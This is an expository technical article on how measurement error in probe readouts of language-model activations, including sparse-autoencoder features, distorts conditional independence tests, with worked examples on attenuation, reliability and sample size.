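# Measurement error in extracted model representations and its effect on conditional independence tests

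## What a conditional independence test on model representations asks

A language model turns every text it processes into large arrays of numbers, called activations, before it produces any output. These activations are the model's *representation* of the text. The term also covers an embedding, which is a vector that condenses the activations. To find out what a representation contains, researchers train a *probe* on it, which is a small, often linear model that takes the activations as input and predicts a labeled quantity, such as a word's part of speech or the sentiment of a review. This quantity is the *target variable*, and the probe's output, which researchers use in its place, is a *readout*.

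A researcher with readouts of several quantities can use a conditional independence test to check whether two of the quantities still carry information about each other once a third is known. Because a readout rarely equals its target variable, the result for the readouts can differ from the result for the targets. The test can find dependence between readouts whose targets are conditionally independent, or fail to find it when the targets are dependent.

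### Independence, and two ways for a test to go wrong

Two variables X and Y are independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given Z, written X ⊥ Y | Z, if the same holds within every value of Z:

P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z).

X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if someone who knows Z learns nothing more about Y from X. X and Y are the *tested variables*, and Z, which may be a set of variables, is the *conditioning variable*. In *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* (Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues, 2026), the null hypothesis is conditional independence, and rejecting it means that X adds information about Y beyond what Z already gives.

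A *false positive*, or type I error, is a rejection when the independence holds. The researcher chooses a tolerated false positive rate in advance, usually 5%, and a test is valid if its real rate is no higher. A *missed dependence*, or type II error, is a failure to reject when a dependence exists. *Power* is the probability that the test rejects when a dependence exists. A test with low power will usually miss a dependence, so a non-rejection is weak evidence of independence unless the test is known to have high power.

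### Reading independences off a graph

Researchers usually get their expectations about independence from a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. In a chain, X → Z → Y, X affects Y only through Z. In a fork, X ← Z → Y, Z is a common cause of X and Y. In both cases X and Y are dependent, and conditioning on Z removes the dependence. In a collider, X → Z ← Y, X and Y are independent, and conditioning on Z makes them dependent. For example, suppose that smoke (X) and a test button (Y) can each set off an alarm (Z). Once the alarm is ringing, learning that nobody pressed the button makes smoke more likely.

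*D-separation* extends this to graphs of any size. As Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) define it in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, a set Z blocks a path between X and Y if Z contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path runs through a collider and Z contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants (the variables it causes directly or through others). A path that Z does not block is active, and Z d-separates X from Y if no path between them is active. The chain and the fork imply the same independence, so no independence test can tell them apart, whereas the collider implies a different pattern.

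Two assumptions connect the graph to test results. The causal Markov condition is that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes, so every d-separation in the graph appears as a conditional independence in the data. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the data contain no conditional independences except those the graph implies. It can fail when paths cancel. In an example from Averin and colleagues, relettered here, A raises B with strength α, B raises C with strength β, and A also lowers C directly with strength αβ. The two effects cancel exactly, so A and C are independent even though A causes C along both paths. Both assumptions cover only the variables in the graph, not noisy measurements of them.

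The fork supplies an example simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose Z is a diner's mood on some evening, X the diner's opinion of the food and Y the diner's opinion of the service, and suppose mood colours both opinions while nothing else connects them. Scale all three to variance 1 and let the effects be linear, with normally distributed noise:

X = 0.7 Z + e_X and Y = 0.7 Z + e_Y.

The two noise terms are independent of Z and of each other, and each has variance 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Mood then correlates 0.7 with each opinion, and the opinions correlate 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other. The partial correlation, which measures the linear association left over after Z, is

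(r_XY − r_XZ · r_YZ) / √((1 − r_XZ²)(1 − r_YZ²)) = (0.49 − 0.49) / 0.51 = 0,

and for normal variables a partial correlation of zero is the same thing as conditional independence. In terms of prediction, knowing the opinion of the food lowers the unexplained variance in the opinion of the service from 1 to 0.76. Knowing the mood lowers it to 0.51, and adding the opinion of the food to the mood leaves it at 0.51. Now let the diners write reviews, run the reviews through a language model, and train one probe for each variable. The probes yield three readouts, X̂, Ŷ and Ẑ, and these are all the researcher has to test with.

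### Three hypotheses that look alike

"Food and service are independent given mood" can mean at least three things. The *world hypothesis* is that diners' opinions of the food and the service are independent given their mood (X ⊥ Y | Z). The *representation hypothesis* is that what the model encodes about the food opinion is independent of what it encodes about the service opinion, given what it encodes about mood. The *readout hypothesis* is that the same relation holds among three columns of numbers extracted from the model (X̂ ⊥ Ŷ | Ẑ).

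A conditional independence test on the three columns tests the readout hypothesis, for which the columns have no measurement error beyond rounding. Running the same model on the same text again reproduces the activations, and a linear probe's output is a weighted sum of them. Error arises when a researcher uses a column to stand for something else, such as a diner's mood, which it may measure poorly even if it measures a direction in activation space perfectly. *Measurement error* is the difference between a readout and its target variable, so it is undefined until the researcher names the target. Its sources range from reviews that give no hint of mood to a badly trained probe.

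It is also possible for only one of the world and representation hypotheses to be true. If a review barely mentions the service, a model may infer the reviewer's opinion of it from the praise for the food, and its encodings of the two opinions are then more strongly associated than the opinions themselves. The hypotheses can differ in a similar way when the variables are texts. Simnacher and colleagues show that independence carries over from texts to their embeddings only under a condition on what the embedding of Z retains.

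Showing that a representation encodes something does not show that the model uses it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examine this gap for sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sparse combinations of thousands of features, ideally one per interpretable concept. They prove that associations between features and output do not in general determine how the output responds when a feature is changed. Two models of the output can agree on every activation that natural text produces and still respond differently to an edit in a direction in which those activations never vary. In one example, chosen after the fact, removing the feature most strongly associated with the answer "Turkish" barely changed that answer's probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four pairs of model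 and autoencoder, predictions from the model's gradients got the sign of a removal's effect right in 91–97% of cases, against 17–35% for predictions from a linear probe. A conditional independence test on recorded activations is also observational evidence, so the same limit applies to it.

Conditional independence tests are used mainly in causal discovery. Algorithms of the type that Averin and colleagues survey start with every pair of variables connected and delete a connection whenever a test finds the pair conditionally independent. A false positive therefore leaves a spurious connection in the graph, while a missed dependence deletes a real one and can cause later steps to assign the wrong directions to arrows. The same tests can check a graph that a researcher drew by hand. In the running example, rejecting X ⊥ Y | Z counts against the plain fork. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable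 Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) points out that existing accounts of the concepts behind activations typically treat those concepts as independent, which is a reason to run such tests on model representations in particular. Averin and colleagues write that analysts can influence accuracy through the choice of test, the significance level and the sample size. When the variables are probe readouts, the quality of the readout also affects accuracy.

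### Conditional probing

Interpretability researchers were asking what a representation encodes beyond a baseline well before anyone framed the question as a test. They commonly trained one probe on the representation and another on a simple baseline, such as a fixed vector for each word regardless of context, then subtracted the scores. Hewitt shows how this goes wrong in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*. In his example sentence, a baseline probe tags 75% of the words with the correct part of speech and fails only because "record" occurs both as a noun and as a verb. A second representation encodes only the words whose tag is not their usual one. A probe on it scores 25%, so the subtraction gives −50 points, even though the representation holds exactly what the baseline lacks.

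Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, repaired this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe takes the baseline B joined to the representation R, the other takes B joined to a row of zeros, and the result is

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0]),

which in the example comes to +25 points. With B in the role of Z, R in the role of X and the property in the role of Y, this looks very much like a measure of conditional dependence.

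The resemblance is only partial. Hewitt and colleagues used V-information, which counts only what a chosen family of functions, V, can extract. They avoided ordinary mutual information because processing a text cannot increase it, so by that measure a scheme that gives every sentence a unique serial number is as informative as a trained language model. If V contains every function, conditional V-information is zero exactly when R ⊥ Y | B, but if V contains only linear classifiers, the equivalence fails in both directions. The measure can be zero despite a nonlinear dependence, and it can be positive under perfect conditional independence. For example, if Y depends on the square of B and R stores that square, adding R can improve a linear probe's predictions even though R is fully determined by B. The method also gives a size in bits rather than a decision with a controlled rate of false positives.

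Conditional probing changed some conclusions about what a representation makes accessible. In ELMo, an older language model with two contextual layers, the subtraction method found 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second, while conditional probing found 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline had been a loss of information about word identity. In the twelve-layer RoBERTa, part-of-speech information beyond word identity lasted into much deeper layers than researchers had thought. Conditioning did not change the results for named entities and sentiment.

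Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, warns that a smaller conditional gain need not mean a worse representation. He trained transformers, the usual architecture of language models, to pool the results of simulated studies, a task in which the best weights depend on a hidden variance that the network has to infer. He compared each probe score with a floor, which is what simple inputs predict alone, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input can predict. When he shifted the data, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 of the target's variance, but the distance between floor and ceiling also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the share of it that the probe recovered stayed at 0.95. The gain fell because the data had become less informative, not because the network had got worse at using them. Garg also rechecked four well-known claims that language models represent geography, Othello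 boards, truth and their users' demographics, using a floor computed from the text alone. Some of the claims held up, but for others the text accounted for most of the score.

### Latent causal probing

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, started from the causal graph instead. They described the training text with a structural causal model, which is a graph together with a rule that generates each variable from its causes. Some of these variables never appear in the text. They tested the representation hypothesis that a model trained only on the text comes to represent these hidden variables, and they did so where the graph is fully known. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on programs that steer a robot through an 8×8 grid, with only the start and end states shown. They then used probes to try to recover the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock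 at each intermediate step.

A probe may succeed by computing the robot's path itself from commands that the activations merely pass along. To separate the probe's contribution from the language model's, Jin and Rinard relabelled the data under a second set of rules that permutes the commands, so that "turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward and "move" turns it right. They then trained a fresh probe on these labels without changing the language model. If the probe did all the computation, it should be equally accurate under either set of rules, so any advantage for the true rules comes from the language model. The permuted rules are a valid baseline only if they are no harder to probe in their own right, which the symmetry of the permutation ensures.

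Subtracting the baseline reversed a ranking. With the most flexible probe, raw accuracy was about 58% for states at program lengths that never appeared as end points in training and about 51% at lengths that did. After the subtraction, the figures were about 7 and 15 points. The result also depended on the choice of baseline. Swapping only left and right produced differences around zero, because the robot then traces a mirror image of its path and the labels hardly change. The method is hard to apply outside synthetic data, since it requires knowing what the text would have looked like under other rules. Jin and Rinard illustrate this difficulty by asking what a world would look like in which "dog" is an adverb.

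Later work has continued to use known generating processes. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences from five hidden processes that are conditionally independent given the visible tokens. Tracking all five jointly would take 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 10. The activations came to occupy about 10 dimensions, and linear regression recovered each process from them. When the researchers added dependencies between the processes, the networks still learned to represent them separately first and expanded that representation only later. For part of training, the representation therefore left out a dependence that the data contained, so the world and representation hypotheses had different answers. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) probes the activations of pretrained language models for the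 graph structure of reasoning problems, with randomly shuffled labels as one control.

### Tests on activations and autoencoder features

Few studies run conditional independence tests on activations or sparse-autoencoder features, and none seems to run the test in the running example, where probes read all of X, Y and Z. The closest is *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025), a preprint that uses knockoffs, which are synthetic copies that mimic how the features correlate with one another but carry no information about the label beyond what the real features give. A feature counts as a discovery if a classifier relies on it clearly more than on its copy. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, 129 of the 512 most active features in a layer of the small model Pythia-70M passed for the sentiment of film reviews.

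Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal is too strong. In the standard theory of knockoffs, the null hypothesis is that a feature is independent of the label *given all the other features*, so a feature that carries signal can still fail the test because another feature duplicates it or because the test lacks power. Enkhbayar describes the null as no true association with the label, which is a different claim. The guarantee on false discoveries also depends on how well the distribution of the knockoff copies fits the features, and Enkhbayar uses a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for features that are often exactly zero (one of the strongest discoveries was active on 5% of sentences).

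*Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) selects autoencoder features derived from text embeddings and checks that a treatment is independent of the discarded features given the selected ones. It does this by comparing a logistic regression of the treatment on the selected features with one on all of them. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) tests learned representations against known causal variables. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) learns a causal graph over autoencoder features by numerical optimisation, without independence tests. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) addresses a different problem, testing whether two models come from separate training runs.

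## Where the measurement error comes from and how large it is

A readout can mismeasure its target because of the labels, the probe, the layer, the wording of the prompt or numerical rounding in the processor. The errors from these sources differ greatly in size. On a fixed text, rounding changes fewer than one in a thousand probe classifications, while retraining a sparse autoencoder with a new random seed can replace more than half of its features.

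### Labels, training data and seeds

Probes learn from labels that are often wrong. Random mistakes in the labels affect the trained probe less as the training set grows, but they still distort every accuracy score the researcher computes against those labels. When the mistakes follow a pattern, the probe learns that pattern. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the stored labels mark some correct answers as incorrect, so a probe trained on them may partly learn to predict how the answers were graded rather than whether they were correct.

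*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains linear probes to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. On the HH-RLHF dataset, the probes reached at most about 60–62% accuracy, and annotators agree with one another only about 63% of the time. A perfect probe could score higher than this agreement rate. If each annotator is right with probability p and errs independently, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.63 when p is about 0.755. A perfect readout of the shared preference would then match a single annotator's label about 75% of the time. On these assumptions, label noise accounts for roughly 25 of the 39 or so percentage points of error and the probe accounts for the rest, so the probe is further from the limit set by the labels than the paper suggests.

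A small training set adds error that may not show up in a probe's accuracy. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains probes with 2,049 parameters on 64 examples, so many different directions separate the two classes perfectly, and the paper warns that the direction may be noisy even where accuracy is not. It checks for this with a bootstrap, retraining the probe on each of 200 resamples of the 32 training pairs, drawn with replacement. It counts a direction as stable if the new directions have a mean cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular).

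Probe accuracy also varies with the random seed. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) probes language models for syntax with three training seeds each. Across seven models, the standard deviation of accuracy ranged from 0 to 0.064, and the three seeds for the most variable model gave 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of 48 items. If so, the best and worst seeds for that model differ by seven correct answers.

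Seed noise also looks smaller when a task is easy, because scores near the maximum have little room to vary. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For Gemma-2-2B, AUC ranged from 0.720 to 0.746 over three seeds before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it averaged 0.996 with a standard deviation of 0.002.

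### The probe, the layer and the text

A linear probe is too weak for a feature that a model stores nonlinearly. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) found that small neural networks predicted grammatical number better than linear probes did in every layer of BERT, an older language model. A probe can also be so flexible that it works out the answer itself. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that complex probes may score higher while inferring features that the network does not use. Direct measurements of how much accuracy comes from the probe's own inference are hard to find. The closest is Jin and Rinard's relabelling baseline, which accounted for most of the raw accuracy of their most flexible probe. Such inference is a problem only for the representation hypothesis, because the world hypothesis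 needs only a correct readout, whether the model or the probe did the inferring.

A probe cannot recover information that a layer does not hold. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained probes to reconstruct parse trees, which show how the words of a sentence depend on one another. In the 3-billion-parameter T5, the probe recovered more than 70% of the links at layer 13 but far fewer at most other layers. When the information is missing, a probe can do no better than predict an average. For example, if a review gives no hint of the diner's mood, the readout will be near the average mood.

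Within a layer, probe accuracy depends on which token the representation is taken from. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, probed three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters for film review sentiment and for spam. On texts where repeated runs produced the same tokens, accuracy fell from 94.6% at the end of the prompt to 87.7% at the twentieth generated token, more than doubling the error rate.

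Prompt wording can be a larger source of error than any of the above. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) builds directions for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model's activations differ when it is being tested from when it is being used. Directions built from two wordings of the same concept agreed far less than directions built from two halves of the data under one wording. In every model family, the correlation between a model's score and its size was positive under some wordings and negative under others.

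*Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) found much less sensitivity. Three versions of a short cue such as "Final answer:" produced hidden states with a mean cosine similarity of 0.95, and the accuracy of the paper's search method stayed between 0.944 and 0.946. The similarity is hard to interpret without a comparison, since hidden states from one model can point in similar directions regardless of the text. Changing a cue at the end of a text is also a smaller change than rewording the contrast that defines the direction.

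### Sparse-autoencoder features that change between training runs

A sparse-autoencoder feature comes without a label, so researchers check whether it reappears when they train the autoencoder again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same activations of Pythia-160M, in the same order, and changed only the seed that sets the starting weights. They paired up the features and counted a pair as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Of the 32,768 features, 42% were shared. In a larger autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in one autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

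Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated a reappearance rate for each feature by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. The average rate was about 0.75. The higher figure may reflect the smaller autoencoder and the looser matching rule, which compares only the vectors that write a feature back. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The shares depend on how the autoencoder keeps its features sparse:

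| Type of autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

TopK keeps only the strongest activations, while JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. At the same reconstruction quality, JumpReLU had about a third as many unstable features. With longer training, TopK's unstable share fell, then levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens. All of these runs used the same data in the same order, so the figures exclude variation from the choice of training text.

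Unstable features respond mostly to rare surface patterns, such as word fragments, and removing them hardly harms the reconstruction. They are not pure noise, though, because together they span much the same subspace of activation space from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features could point in any direction and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 unrestricted features reappeared almost every time, and those in the plane only about 25% of the time. An autoencoder can recover the plane in each run but represent it with different axes. A researcher who uses one such feature as a readout is therefore using an arbitrary axis, and the whole subspace would be more reproducible. A plausible description of a feature does not show that it is stable, because autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 also earned high scores for their automatic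 explanations, although few of their features were stable.

### Numerical non-determinism

The order in which a processor adds numbers can depend on how many texts it handles at once (the batch size). Each addition rounds the result, so the order affects the last digits of the sum. A model therefore reproduces its activations exactly only if settings such as the batch size and the number format stay the same.

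Khatri compared the same probe's verdicts between runs that differed in these settings. At the end of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. At the twentieth generated token, 2.8% changed, nearly all in cases where rounding had changed which word the model chose and the two runs had continued with different text. In those cases 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the text matched. When the runs used 32-bit arithmetic and differed only in batch size, none of 201,960 verdicts changed. Both tasks were easy, and Khatri expects probes on harder tasks to be more sensitive. Even so, a researcher who fixes the text before extracting activations can usually ignore this source of error.

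### Four error models

The effect of an error on a test depends on how the error relates to the target and to the other variables. In the *classical* model, the readout is the target plus independent noise:

X̂ = X + U, with U independent of X.

The readout then varies more than its target, since Var(X̂) = Var(X) + Var(U). Rounding and seed noise are roughly of this kind.

In the *Berkson* model, the target is the readout plus independent noise:

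X = X̂ + U, with U independent of X̂.

In the Berkson model, the target varies more than the readout. This model fits a probe trained to minimise squared error, because the ideal probe outputs E[X | R], the mean of X given the representation R. The remainder, X − E[X | R], averages zero at every value of the readout, but it is independent of the readout only if its spread is also the same everywhere. For normal variables with mean zero, the classical and Berkson models differ only in scale, and multiplying a classical readout by Var(X)/Var(X̂) turns it into a Berkson one. Rescaling a variable neither creates nor removes dependence, so the distinction matters less for conditional independence tests than for regression slopes.

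For categories, the standard description is *misclassification* with a confusion matrix M, whose entry M_ij is the probability of readout i when the target is j:

P(X̂ = i) = Σ_j M_ij · P(X = j).

Suppose the diner's mood is either good or bad, and a probe has this matrix:

| | Mood good | Mood bad |
|---|---|---|
| Readout "good" | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Readout "bad" | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If half of all evenings are good, the readout is "good" on 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 55% of all evenings. The error cannot be classical because it depends on the true mood. A wrong readout is always too low when the mood is good and too high when it is bad.

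All three models usually come with the assumption that the readout carries no information about the other variables beyond what its target carries, X̂ ⊥ (Y, Z) | X. That assumption fails when the *error depends on other variables*, as in

X̂ = X + cY + U,

or when the confusion matrix changes with Y. A food probe behaves this way if praise for the service raises its output. Least-squares training encourages such leakage. If a representation holds only a faint trace of the food opinion but a clear one of the service opinion, and the two opinions are correlated in the training data, the best prediction of the first uses both.

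### Estimating reliability

*Reliability* is the share of a readout's variance that comes from its target, which is the squared correlation between the two. Under the classical model,

reliability = Corr(X̂, X)² = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(U)).

If mood has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25, the reliability is 1/1.25 = 0.80. Reliability depends on the texts as well as the probe, so the same error gives a reliability of 0.50 on reviews whose writers' moods have a variance of 0.25. Reliability also limits how strongly a readout can correlate with other quantities. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a measure with reliability 0.40, which can correlate at most √0.40 ≈ 0.63 with a perfectly measured quantity.

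Researchers can estimate reliability from repeated readouts without knowing the true values. Suppose a researcher trains two mood probes on separate halves of the labelled data and applies both to 1,000 new reviews. If the errors are classical, equally large and independent of each other, they don't contribute to the covariance between the readouts, which then equals Var(X). If each readout has a variance of 1.25 and their covariance is 1.00, the reliability of each is 1.00/1.25 = 0.80. Averaging the readouts would give a more reliable measure, so the reliability estimate should be for whichever version is used in the test. For language models that classify users' states, *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) reports reliabilities of 0.93–0.99 for several measures from a single run.

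A labelled validation set allows a direct comparison of the readout with the target. Suppose 200 diners recorded their mood before writing, and one of the two probes correlates 0.80 with those records. Its reliability is then 0.80² = 0.64, with a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.71. If the records are accurate, regressing the readout on X, Y and Z together also shows whether the error depends on Y or Z, which repeats cannot show.

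The disagreement between the two estimates has two simple explanations. First, the recorded moods may contain independent error. If their reliability is 0.80, the squared correlation of 0.64 understates the probe's reliability, which is 0.64/0.80 = 0.80. Second, the records may be accurate and the two probes may share an error. For instance, both might respond to long reviews regardless of mood.

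### Why agreement and accuracy are not reliability

A shared error S adds to the covariance between repeats just as the target does:

X̂₁ = X + S + U₁ and X̂₂ = X + S + U₂.

If S is unrelated to X, the correlation between the repeats is (Var(X) + Var(S)) / (Var(X) + Var(S) + Var(U)), which can be close to 1 even if S has a larger variance than X. With variances of 1 for X, 1 for S and 0.05 for U, the correlation between the repeats is 0.98, while the reliability is 0.49.

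Repeating a measurement exposes only the errors that differ between repeats. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) separates repeats of the same prompt from repeats with changed settings or model versions and repeats with reworded prompts. For probes, the equivalents include a second extraction, which exposes rounding, and a new seed or training sample, which exposes noise from training. None of these repeats exposes a fault in the labels that every version of the probe has learned. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), some models gave byte-identical answers on every repeat, a correlation of 1.00, which the paper calls code-stability rather than reliability across different forms of a test.

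Questionnaires can reliably measure how language models describe themselves without being valid measures of how they behave. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports internal consistency of at least 0.93 for its scales and correlations of at least 0.965 between repeated runs, but it also finds a gap between the models' self-descriptions and their behaviour.

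Probe accuracy is also a poor substitute for reliability because it can be high when reliability is low. With equally many good and bad evenings, the probe in the confusion matrix above is right 85% of the time, but its reliability, measured as its squared correlation with mood, is only 0.49. If one evening in ten is good, accuracy falls to 81% and reliability to 0.22. A probe that always outputs "bad" would then be right 90% of the time but carry no information about mood.

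Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while individual readouts change, because the changes cancel. In Khatri's study, 2.76% of verdicts at the twentieth generated token changed between runs, but accuracy differed by an average of 0.31 percentage points. A score can also reflect something other than the target. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, a simple rule based on length beat both hidden-state probes tested against it in all 20 runs.

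### Two studies of misleading probe scores

Canby and colleagues examined causal probing, in which researchers use a probe to edit a property in a model's activations and then observe how the output changes. They tested BERT's choice of verb in sentences like "The boy with the keys … the door", where the verb must agree in number with "boy" rather than "keys". They used separate probes, trained on other data, to check whether an edit had fully changed the intended property (completeness) and left the other one alone (selectivity). They define "reliability" as the harmonic mean of these two scores, not as a share of variance.

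In the last layer, the checking probes identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy, but no editing method scored well on both criteria. The best, AlterRep, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. INLP, which uses the same classifiers to erase a property instead of reversing it, scored 0.33 and 0.78. A property can thus be almost perfectly predictable from the activations even when there is no clean way to isolate it. This evidence covers only one small model and two binary properties. The checking probes may also fail on edited activations, which are unlike anything in their training data, and Canby and colleagues suspect that this happens with erasure in particular. Guo and colleagues later found similar evidence in newer models, where linear probes used for removal usually got the sign of an effect wrong.

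Agarwal and colleagues tested whether probe scores predict behaviour by training three kinds of syntax probe on 32 open models and evaluating the models on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Across models, none of the three probe scores significantly predicted overall accuracy, and the best explained about 5% of the variance. Among 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words like "himself" with their antecedents produced a significant fit. A control probe, trained to recover distances between word meanings rather than syntax, produced a significant fit on a different phenomenon, so a single significant fit is weak evidence that syntax probe scores predict behaviour.

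For individual sentences in four difficult sets, they also checked whether the probe found the relevant grammatical link and whether the model passed the pair. In three of the sets, these two results agreed only 40–60% of the time for most models. Two unrelated outcomes that each succeed 60% of the time would agree 52% of the time. *Encoded but Not Decoded* examines the gap between encoded syntax and behaviour in newer models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 4.

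Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing does not reliably reveal a model's knowledge of syntax. But their probes did recover most of the links in the parse trees, so a better interpretation is that even a probe that recovers parse trees well is a poor measure of grammatical competence. The comparison across models is weaker than the one across sentences because it rests on 32 points, most of them with similar scores, and because error in the probe scores would flatten the regression line and hide part of any real relationship.

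## Error in the two tested variables hides dependence

In a conditional independence test, measurement error in X and Y makes real dependence harder to find but does not create false dependence, provided two conditions hold. First, the errors in X̂ and Ŷ must be independent, so that neither error carries information about the other readout or its target. Two probes that share an error violate this condition and can produce false dependence. Second, the conditioning variable Z must be either absent or measured exactly. Z is exact when it is a fact recorded with the text, such as which restaurant a review is about. If the researcher has to read Z from the model as well, the test can find false dependence. *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* (2012) points out that a noisy stand-in for Z no longer d-separates X from Y.

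### Attenuation

Suppose both readouts follow the classical model, X̂ = X + U and Ŷ = Y + V, with errors that are uncorrelated with each other and with both targets. The errors then add nothing to the covariance:

Cov(X̂, Ŷ) = Cov(X, Y) + Cov(X, V) + Cov(U, Y) + Cov(U, V) = Cov(X, Y).

They do increase the variance of each readout. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so it shrinks:

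Corr(X̂, Ŷ) = Corr(X, Y) · √(reliability of X̂ · reliability of Ŷ).

The psychologist Charles Spearman published this result in 1904, and statisticians call the effect attenuation. It leaves a true correlation of zero unchanged, but reduces a true correlation of 0.3 to 0.3 × √0.42 ≈ 0.19 when the two variables are measured with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6. The derivation does not require normal distributions.

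A larger sample does not reduce attenuation. It narrows the uncertainty around the attenuated correlation of 0.19, not around the true correlation of 0.3. Spearman (1910) wrote that making the series of measurements longer does not help at all, and Udny Yule made the same point in his textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*.

The formula also holds when both targets have only two values, although the error then cannot be classical. Suppose each of the two opinions is good or bad equally often, and two probes measure them with the same error rates as the earlier mood probe, whose reliability was 0.49. A true correlation of 0.3 then appears as 0.3 × 0.49 ≈ 0.15, about half its true value, even though both probes are fairly accurate.

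Conditioning on an exact Z makes the attenuation worse. Z explains part of the variance of X but none of the variance of the error, so less signal is left to set against the same noise. Within a fixed value of Z, the reliability of X̂ is

Var(X | Z) / (Var(X | Z) + Var(U)).

In the running example, each opinion has a variance of 0.51 among diners in the same mood. A food readout with a reliability of 0.7 across all diners has an error variance of 1/0.7 − 1 ≈ 0.43, so its reliability among diners in the same mood is 0.51/0.94 ≈ 0.54. For a service readout with a reliability of 0.6 across all diners, the same calculation gives 0.43. If slow kitchens spoil both opinions, and the true partial correlation given mood is therefore 0.3 rather than zero, the partial correlation between the readouts is 0.3 × √(0.54 × 0.43) ≈ 0.15. A researcher who uses the ordinary reliabilities in Spearman's formula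 will expect 0.19 and plan too small a study.

### The cost in sample size

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the sample that gives 80% power to detect a correlation r is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r))² + 3,

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which makes the spread of a sample correlation nearly constant. A partial correlation needs one more observation for each conditioning variable. With the figures above, the requirements are:

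| Quantity tested | True value | Value in readouts | Sample needed with targets | Sample needed with readouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.30 | 0.19 | 85 | 206 |
| Partial correlation given exact mood | 0.30 | 0.15 | 86 | about 370 |

For small correlations, the required sample size is roughly inversely proportional to the product of the two reliabilities. Here the product is 0.42, so testing the plain correlation takes about 1/0.42 ≈ 2.4 times as many reviews as it would without measurement error. A researcher who ignores the error and collects 85 reviews has about 43% power instead of 80%.

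Dividing the observed correlation between two variables by the square root of the product of their reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation, but it does not restore the lost power. If 85 reviews yield a correlation of 0.194, the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.39. The correction raises the estimate to 0.30 and changes the interval to −0.03 to 0.60. It multiplies the estimate and both ends of the interval by the same factor, so an interval that contained zero still contains it.

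### Readouts cannot share more information than their targets

Spearman's formula concerns only correlation, and two variables can be dependent without being correlated. A more general argument covers every kind of dependence and almost every kind of readout. It assumes that each readout depends only on its own target, on Z and on its own independent noise:

P(x̂, ŷ | x, y, z) = P(x̂ | x, z) · P(ŷ | y, z).

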